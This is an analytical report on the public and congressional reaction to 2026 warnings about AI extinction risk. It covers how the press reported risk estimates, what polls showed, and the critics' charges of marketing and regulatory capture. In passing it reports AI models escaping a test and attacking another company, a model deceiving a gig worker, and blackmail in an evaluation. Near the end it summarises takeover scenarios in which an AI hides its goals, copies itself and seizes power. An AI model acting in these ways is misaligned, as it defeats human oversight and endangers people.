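In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company, and over 1,100 AI workers signed a letter about slowing down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only days before Coxon resigned. Bullock had already described a remarkable shift in Washington's debate about AI in July, and dated it to the April announcement that Anthropic's Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities.

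Voters were also angry about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Opposition had only become a majority view in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's resignation. People who resent data centres for raising their bills may be more willing to believe that the owners are reckless, although electricity prices have no bearing on whether AI will kill people.

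With elections eight weeks away, Democrats also had an interest in blaming Republicans for inaction. Anthropic's planned share sale gave the press and the company's opponents another reason to pay attention. Because all of these causes were present at once and there is no comparison case, nobody can work out how many of the 150 million views each contributed.

### Speeding up, reframing and causing

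The warning's effect on particular bills is easier to trace because their sponsors left a dated record. A warning may lead to a bill that nobody would otherwise have written, bring forward one that was already coming, or change the reasons legislators give for a bill without changing its timing.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus* (LaCasse, 2026), a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cited Semafor's sources as saying that the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill "was motivated largely by the resignation" of Coxon. But the Semafor story, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), described the bill as already "in-the-works" and said only that the warnings had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention. According to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026), Klobuchar had told a hearing on 30 July that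 she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess. Coxon resigned almost six weeks after that hearing, so his resignation can't have caused the bill.

He did not clearly speed it up either. Gold's sources thought the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week, but Klobuchar had already promised to act when Congress returned from recess, which was due to happen that week. The senators then did not introduce the bill that week.

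The alarm may even have slowed the bill down. Cruz had described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which both parties can fear without believing in superintelligence. After 8 September, advocacy groups were asking the same negotiators for binding standards against existential risks, and Sanders was about to offer a ban. Such demands can make a compromise that seemed adequate in July look weak. But the senators also disagreed about details unrelated to extinction, and nothing on record shows that Coxon's warning made those disagreements worse.

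The evidence of reframing is much better. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill in response to a hacking incident, and in September Lieu promoted it as an answer to a warning of extinction. Trahan did something similar with the FRONTIER Act when she wrote that safety researchers were resigning and powerful models were breaking out of their laboratories.

A new reason for passing a bill may not match what the bill does. A kill switch would help if a company noticed a dangerous model while it was still running on the company's own computers. It would do little about copies that had already spread across the internet, the kind of disaster Amodei described that week. Trahan cited resigning researchers in support of the FRONTIER Act, but the bill as introduced gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, an omission that ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*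 had criticized in July.

The proposed select committee is the response that the warning most likely caused. Gallego proposed it in the days after Coxon's post and cited Hubinger's estimate. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same request on 29 September. The warning may not have been the only cause, since Lieu had privately suggested a House version to his party's leaders, and it isn't clear when he started. LaCasse reported that the House committee could issue subpoenas. The main obstacle was that members of existing committees didn't want to lose their authority over AI.

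### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg suggests another way to understand the reaction, based on what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade in 1999. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind. When someone expresses a fear publicly, others find it easier to imagine and repeat, which makes it come to mind more easily still. The fear can spread this way without new evidence.

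Some of the people in a cascade are learning from each other. Suppose lawmakers start at even odds on whether a danger is real, and each privately receives a hint that is right two times out of three. They speak in turn, and anyone left undecided follows her own hint. If the first two say the danger is real, the odds rise to 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. If the third lawmaker's hint suggests the danger is imaginary, her odds fall to 2 to 1, so she still says it is real. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so a hundred lawmakers would all say the danger is real because of the first two hints. If the danger is imaginary, both of those hints will be wrong one time in nine.

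Other people join a cascade because they fear what others will think if they don't. The ranking member who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously. Politicians have many reasons to speak anonymously, but if others kept quiet out of this fear, Congress had more doubts than its public statements suggest.

A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one so, as Lichtenberg points out, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim. A listener also shouldn't count each lawmaker's alarm as separate evidence, since most of the lawmakers had learned of the danger from the same few posts. Agreement among Hubinger, Marks and Benton is stronger evidence because they had seen how Anthropic's models behave. But they work at the same company and discuss the same ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses.

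Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around an old chemical dump. They argued that the evidence of harm to residents was thin, but public alarm in 1978 contributed to the Superfund law on toxic waste, which Congress passed more than two years later. By that standard, three months without a vote on AI doesn't show that Coxon's warning failed.

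### Whether the number mattered

The BBC asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure the next day, and Reuters quoted it in its report on Congress. Newport found the replies from Hubinger and his colleagues more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made similar claims before.

But Coxon's post, the one with over 100 million views, contained no probability. Solender's account of the reactions in Congress quotes Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans but omits his 10% figure. The remarks by Luna, Kelly, Cruz, Lieu and Moran that the press quoted that week don't include it either. The coalition wrote to the Senate about "plausibly existential" risks. Two months later, Hickenlooper wrote about growing risks of "a catastrophic incident" in the short term.

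Gallego is the main exception, but his proposal didn't depend on the figure. A select committee would be a reasonable way to study a risk of 1% or 10%, and he also wanted it to examine jobs, children's safety, elections and energy. If Hubinger had agreed with Coxon without giving a percentage, Gallego couldn't have cited it in his letter, but he could still have asked for the same committee.

It is harder to say what would have happened if Hubinger had kept quiet. His reply confirmed from inside Anthropic that Coxon was not alone, and it came so soon after the resignation that almost everyone in Washington heard about the two together. Posts by members of Congress from the hours between the resignation and the reply could show whether the alarm had begun before he gave his estimate.

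## How the press reports the numbers and how the public responds

Most people who have heard Hubinger's estimate probably heard it from a journalist. Writing on X about the chance that AI kills all humans, he said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A faithful report would include the outcome, the "more than", the period, and the fact that he was speaking for himself.

### Two figures on their way to the headline

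The BBC's opening sentence, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), includes "he believes", "greater than 10%" and "within the next decade". The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also includes the ten-year period and attributes the estimate to an Anthropic researcher. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits the period.

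All three merged two of Hubinger's sentences. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, then gave a probability, presumably that it will. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone is only a 10% chance that it becomes able to. Few readers will take the wording that literally, but a legislator who quotes the headline is making a weaker claim than Hubinger did.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, printed Hubinger's post in full, but the headline left out "more than" and "personally". Her opening sentence also described the 10% as the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition he hadn't stated. Readers could conclude that good safeguards would bring the risk below 10%, and Hubinger may well agree.

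Newsradio 600 KOGO's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), omits the number and replaces the ten-year period with "soon." The least accurate headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), credits Coxon with a number he never gave and moves the deadline to 2030, though the article correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger. Some changes made the claim milder. Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a description that would also fit a one-in-a-billion chance.

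Amodei's 25% was vaguer, so journalists had to interpret more of it themselves. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, though Amodei had spoken only of things going "really, really badly". Axios added that he had given 25% before, but he had given a range. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean anything from threats to "societal systems" to existential risks. Windows Central wrote of "AI dooming us all" but tied the 25% to job losses in the article's web address.

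Axios had already gone further in its June 2025 column, attributing a "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5" chance that AI "wipes away our species" to "the very makers of AI". Amodei's range was broader. The column also quoted Pichai, who gave no number. Lex Fridman, who gave about 10%, is an AI researcher better known for his podcast.

Journalists have some excuse, because they had to guess what Amodei meant by 25%. VandeHei, who interviewed him on stage, could have settled this by asking whether the figure included futures in which most people survive.

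These examples don't show how often reporters change such figures, and nobody seems to have counted. The closest content analysis is Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite it for the claim that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. Roe and Perkins studied how headlines portray AI in general, so their findings can't show whether headlines reproduce quoted probabilities accurately.

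### Would you board the plane?

In the same column, Axios asked, "Would you get on a plane at those odds?" It then asked whether you would build the plane and let others on. The second question fits AI better because a passenger who knows the risk can stay at home, but nobody can opt out of a world that contains superintelligence, and the companies have not asked most people for their consent.

The comparison also shows that the exact number may not matter. Commercial jets have a fatal accident about once in several million flights, so a plane with a 0.1% chance of crashing would be as unacceptable as one with a 10% chance. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, argues more generally that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

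But the comparison obscures where the number comes from. If one flight in ten crashed, the airline would soon find out, because the chance of completing even 30 flights without a crash is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Hinton's 10% is a judgement about something that has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Someone who pictures an aeroplane will assume that engineers have measured the risk.

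Not knowing how risky a plane is is hardly a reason to board it, though. Aviation regulators don't let airlines carry passengers in a new type of plane until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe. The comparison is therefore a better argument for making AI companies prove their systems safe than for any particular p(doom). It represents the benefits of AI less well, since a passenger who stays behind loses only a trip. Amodei would say that AI is more like an operation, and a patient might accept a 10% chance of dying in surgery if her disease were likely to kill her anyway. The comparison also assumes that refusing keeps you safe. According to the race reply, it doesn't, because another company would expose the same people to the risk.

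In September 2026 Axios published a more careful version of the airplane analogy, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that "the next generation of aircraft" has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is closer to Hubinger's view, since he considers existing models low-risk. A passenger could sensibly take today's flight and still want Boeing to stop work on the next plane.

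### What people hear in a percentage

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) complained, much as Cosmos Institute did, that most non-technical people, including journalists, take "10%" for an expert estimate. He offered no data, but psychologists have found that people often misread percentages even when they are based on expert measurements. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. Like the forecast, a p(doom) doesn't specify what it is a percentage of.

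The format of a probability also affects how people respond to it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that similar patients had a "20% chance" of becoming violent, 21% of the clinicians refused. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused, perhaps because this wording made them picture violent people. Axios's "1 in 10" may therefore frighten readers more than Hubinger's ">10%".

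Readers may also react much less to the size of a probability than its author expects. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied how people choose between gambles and in 1992 fitted a curve to the results. When a gamble could lose money, a typical person treated a probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

By this formula, 1% counts as about 4%, 10% as 17% and 25% as 29%. Amodei's 25% is 2.5 times 10% but has only about 1.7 times the weight.

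People seem to respond less to changes in probability when they dread the outcome. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found in 2001 that people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. If extinction is more like the shock than the loss of $20, a senator who persuaded voters that the risk was 1% rather than 25% might calm them very little. But none of these experiments was about extinction, and the participants knew the probabilities, so the exact figures probably don't carry over.

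### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI was already spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases, and critics feared that stories about extinction would distract from these harms and so benefit technology companies. The objection could apply to any public p(doom), even an accurate one.

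Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

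The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study the rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

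One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). In the third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The third study deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants and each rated every type of harm, while the 3,000 people in the second study rated only one statement of each type.

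This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people answered right after reading, and months of coverage might affect them differently. The distraction argument is also about institutions, which an experiment that shows headlines to individuals can't test. A Senate committee has a limited number of hearings, and one on extinction can displace one on discrimination even if every senator worries about both.

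Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, not a probability. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how the number itself affects support for regulation, for example by randomly telling people that a scientist puts the risk at 1%, 10% or 25%, or just calls it serious. There also seems to be no experiment on whether support changes with who gives the number or whether other experts disagree. The existing research on officials doesn't test these effects either. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares survey answers from 2022 and 2023, so it can't show how an official would react to a p(doom).

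Two other surveys bear on the question but can't answer it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked American voters and AI experts how likely AI was to cause extinction in "the next decade or two", and whether to speed up, slow down or pause its development. Voters rated AI's risks as more likely than the experts did and favoured slower progress. But people who already distrust AI may give both answers, whatever numbers they have heard. Respondents also gave their estimates of the likelihood on a slider that moved in steps of 1%, so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high.

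*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Some respondents may also have meant that they had no idea, since Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that people often say "50%" to mean this.

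### Polls before and after the warnings

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024. Other polls have worded the question differently. A YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) asked whether AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a similar question after the September warnings. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll from early summer 2026 that asked whether extinction was likely. Politico asked how great the risk was a week after Coxon resigned, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI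 could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Date | Source and sample | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| August 2023 | WIOD, registered voters | AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
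| November–December 2024 | MarketingProfs, 1,110 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain, 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The Express Tribune, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| 30 September 2026 (release) | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults nationwide | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

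The wording differs across the last three rows, so they don't show that Coxon and Hubinger more than doubled the number of frightened Americans. The 27% called extinction likely, whereas people could choose "moderate risk" even if they put the chance at 2%. The August 2023 poll and Quinnipiac's are the closest match in wording, and the share hardly changed between them. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

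Worry about AI has become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. YouGov had already found concern rising during 2025, so the September warnings can't account for all of the increase. The new gap may make it harder to pass bipartisan legislation. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

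The press exaggerated some of these polls, as it had the probabilities. Politico's respondents rated a risk, but Common Dreams described them as afraid in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) described them as terrified in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Reuters based *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on a rise in the share who thought AI was harming society, from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the change is 3 × √2, or about 4 points, so there may have been no rise.

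Support for slowing AI development is high but depends on the options offered. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Politico offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, and 48% chose to pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support was highest for independent safety standards, which 86% favoured even if they slowed development. None of these questions mentioned a probability of extinction.

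About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% called the warnings marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. The two results are compatible, because someone can believe Amodei is sincerely frightened and still not trust him to run Anthropic.

These worries seem to have decided few votes, at least before September. In the early summer poll that Jain presented, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but did not name it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

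## How critics dismiss the numbers

In Politico's September poll, 26% of respondents said AI leaders' warnings of extinction were marketing. Some critics suspect AI companies of wanting laws that their smaller rivals can't afford to obey. Others object that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone.

### Fear as advertising

Anyone who says a product might end civilisation is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. The columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026). The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

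Companies sometimes make a model sound scarier than the evidence warrants. In 2023 OpenAI described how GPT-4 had persuaded a gig worker to solve an online test meant to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's account left out the experimenters' prompts and interventions, and suggests that such stories are more effective than paid advertising. Other people's retellings can exaggerate further. An interviewee in the documentary *The AI Doc* says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail someone on its own. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), replied that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result.

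Some analysts also think talk of doom is good for business. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that if the models are so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. His argument is much stronger for hacking than for extinction, because a bank can buy protection against hackers but not against extinction. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers feared the talk could backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company.

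If the numbers are marketing, people should give them mostly when they have something to sell. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), an AFP report, noted that both companies sharpened their warnings in June, the month they announced preliminary filings for a stock market listing. Gary Marcus said their talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing". But according to the same report, each company was releasing a new model every four to six weeks, so a warning on any day would fall within three weeks of a launch. Listings are much rarer, so a warning that coincides with one is more suspicious. Still, the listings can't explain Amodei's range, which he gave in 2023 and has barely changed since.

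The fear also predates the companies, as Goedecke pointed out. David Krueger, who later sat on Sanders's panel, told Canadian MPs that this made the idea of a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Companies can still exploit a fear they didn't invent, and Krueger conceded that executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

The marketing charge also does badly at predicting who gives the warnings.

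| Speaker | Position when speaking | View of the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | Retired from Google | 10–20% |
| Bengio, 2023 | University researcher | About 20% |
| Coxon, 2026 | Had just given up his Anthropic shares | Could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25%, for a broader catastrophe |
| Jensen Huang, 2026 | Runs Nvidia | Hinton's figure has no basis in science |
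| Satya Nadella, 2023 | Runs Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI |
| Jeff Bezos, 2018 | Ran Amazon | Fear of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2016 | Runs Facebook, now Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |

Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have at least as much to sell as Anthropic. If predicting doom were good advertising, their chief executives would be passing up an easy way to promote their products. In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes Zuckerberg asking Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. A critic could reply that fear helps a small company raise money but hurts it once it is large. That would fit Altman, whose language softened as OpenAI grew, but not Amodei, who called for a slowdown while his company was preparing to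 go public.

Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing in the thread that Axios quoted, "This is not a marketing stunt." The shares he gave up are better evidence than this denial, since an advertiser would also deny it. The charge is also hard to disprove because nearly any statement can be read as marketing. As Axios observed, almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious. People hear hype when executives promise that AI will transform their lives, and fear-based marketing when executives warn of catastrophe.

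Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a more political version of the argument. He argues that AI companies use enormous future dangers to draw attention away from present ones, and that they did this in 2023 while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. American cigarette companies used a different tactic after a meeting in December 1953, when they answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. As evidence that catastrophic AI risk was a new subject for governments, Kayser-Bril writes that official documents, such as one from the US in 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But the Obama White House's main report on AI, published in October 2016, did mention the fear that superintelligent machines could make humans extinct, although it concluded that this concern should have little effect on current policy.

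### Rules that only large companies can afford

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. If a safety law cost every AI developer $5 million a year, a startup with $50 million in annual revenue would pay a tenth of its revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would pay less than a hundredth of one percent. A large company can therefore gain from a law that costs it money if the law hurts its rivals more.

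In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a short essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, argued that too many people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks as calling the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

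The dispute was mainly about state laws. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on them, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After Congress dropped the moratorium, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, so Anthropic was hardly alone in opposing it. He added that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

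The exemption exists but is narrower than he made it sound. Only companies above the threshold have to publish a full safety framework. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. But training on that scale is so expensive that few startups will attempt it. Anthropic has since supported similar exemptions. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing for all sufficiently capable models, with an exemption for less capable models built by startups and universities.

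Amodei also argued that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This reply is weaker, because a company might want many startups to build products on its model and very few to build competing models.

The exemptions also don't protect every rival. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay the same $5 million as Anthropic, but the payment would be about a hundred times as large a share of its revenue. Amodei's July proposals would have covered powerful open models, which compete with Anthropic's on price. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, the training of smaller models on a larger model's outputs. He defended the crackdown as a way to stop China from getting around export controls on chips, but it would also protect Anthropic's business. Critics who suspect self-interest have a better case here than on startups. But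 Anthropic's record of asking to weaken parts of federal bills is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden its competitors with rules.

Sacks and Amodei argued again in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks expected models to wait for approval while China pressed ahead. Amodei said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He admitted that large chains probably cope with such rules more easily. A frontier model also costs far more than a restaurant, so AI has far fewer competitors to lose.

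### The money behind the warnings

Sacks widened his accusation in November 2025, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network that he said wealthy effective altruists had funded with $1 billion. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he was relying on research by Weiss-Blatt. She had documented hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or even moratoriums, and traced much of their money to a few donors. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was "by far" the largest funder.

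*Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, preserves the post in which Weiss-Blatt explains her total. Two summaries of public data had come to $500 million and $883 million. She added $665 million that both had left out, a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. This took her totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Her total therefore seems to mix money one group received with grants others paid out. It also includes money for studying and reducing the risk, so it overstates spending on persuading the public.

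Weiss-Blatt also found that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about.

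Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked: 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the US, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that this gap is little evidence of donors' influence. In YouGov's polls, Americans' concern that AI would end the human race declined between 2023 and late 2024, although the groups were well funded throughout.

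The donors do have a conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so they stood to gain from rules that favoured the company. But some of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's list want a moratorium on advanced AI, which would presumably reduce the value of those investments. Anthropic told the newspaper that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

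### What a motive can tell a listener

AI might be dangerous even if Amodei gained from frightening voters, just as fires are dangerous even though people who sell smoke alarms gain from warning about them. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* called the September warnings "an op" and then said that people should take the concerns seriously.

A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from a warning. Suppose a scientist with nothing to gain would call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. A listener who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, after hearing the warning. Suppose instead that an executive who profits from fear would give the same warning 90% of the time if AI is dangerous and 60% of the time if it isn't. His warning should move her only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If he would give it whether or not AI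 is dangerous, she should stay at 50%. His self-interest gives her no reason to go below 50%, so people who take it as proof that AI is safe are mistaken.

She should apply the same discount to people who profit when others aren't worried about AI. Huang sells chips to companies that a slowdown would hurt, so his dismissal of Hinton's 10% estimate is weak evidence about the risk. She needs to discount only claims she has to take on trust. If outsiders can check records of a model breaking into another company's servers, those records are equally good evidence whoever releases them.

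Insiders can also be unreliable without being dishonest. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people worse commentators on AI, partly because most of their predictions have been wrong. That is too harsh on their recent forecasts of AI progress, which were more accurate than the superforecasters'. But AI research attracts people who already expect AI to change the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, and they then work with like-minded colleagues. Coxon could have that kind of bias despite losing shares.

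### Whether anyone has shown a route to extinction

Gary Marcus knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, and he called the extinction threat "overblown" in The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI was already causing harm but that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. He defended Coxon against people spreading falsehoods about his career and valued his account of what people inside the companies believe, but objected that Coxon had mixed what he was in a position to know with speculation outside his expertise.

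Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who builds models of complex social systems, set out the gap more formally. He uses a standard formula from risk analysis,

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*,

where *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For a flood, these would be the chance of the river rising, the value of the houses beside it and the share of that value the water would destroy. In the warnings about AI, Benthall complains, the hazard is just "AI", which could mean almost anything. The exposure is as vague as Samuel Marks's "similarly bad outcomes". Nobody specifies what would make humanity vulnerable.

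Benthall points out that when people do give details, the immediate hazard is usually something other than AI, such as an engineered virus or nuclear weapons. Virologists and arms experts know more about those than AI researchers do. If such a virus is possible, someone may eventually make one without AI, so he would put more effort into public health and laws against making it. This is good advice, but timing matters more than he allows. If AI makes a weapon possible in 2030 instead of 2080, or lets thousands of people make what only a few could before, governments have much less time to prepare.

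Newport describes a narrower hazard. He thinks Hubinger must mean programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out, and that have hacking tools, few safety checks and no human supervision for days at a time. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, but he expects them to do a lot of damage and wants companies to stop developing them. He thinks stopping would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost nothing in projected revenue.

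Researchers who expect catastrophe do describe how it could happen, though in general terms. Axios sorted their scenarios into those where people use AI as a weapon and those where people lose control of it. In the loss-of-control scenarios, an AI system pursues goals nobody intended, hides this from its developers, copies itself beyond their reach and gains enough power that people can't stop it. Axios reported that Christiano expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless they first find more robust ways to align it. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks the loss of control could also be gradual, and considers human disempowerment and extinction more likely than not.

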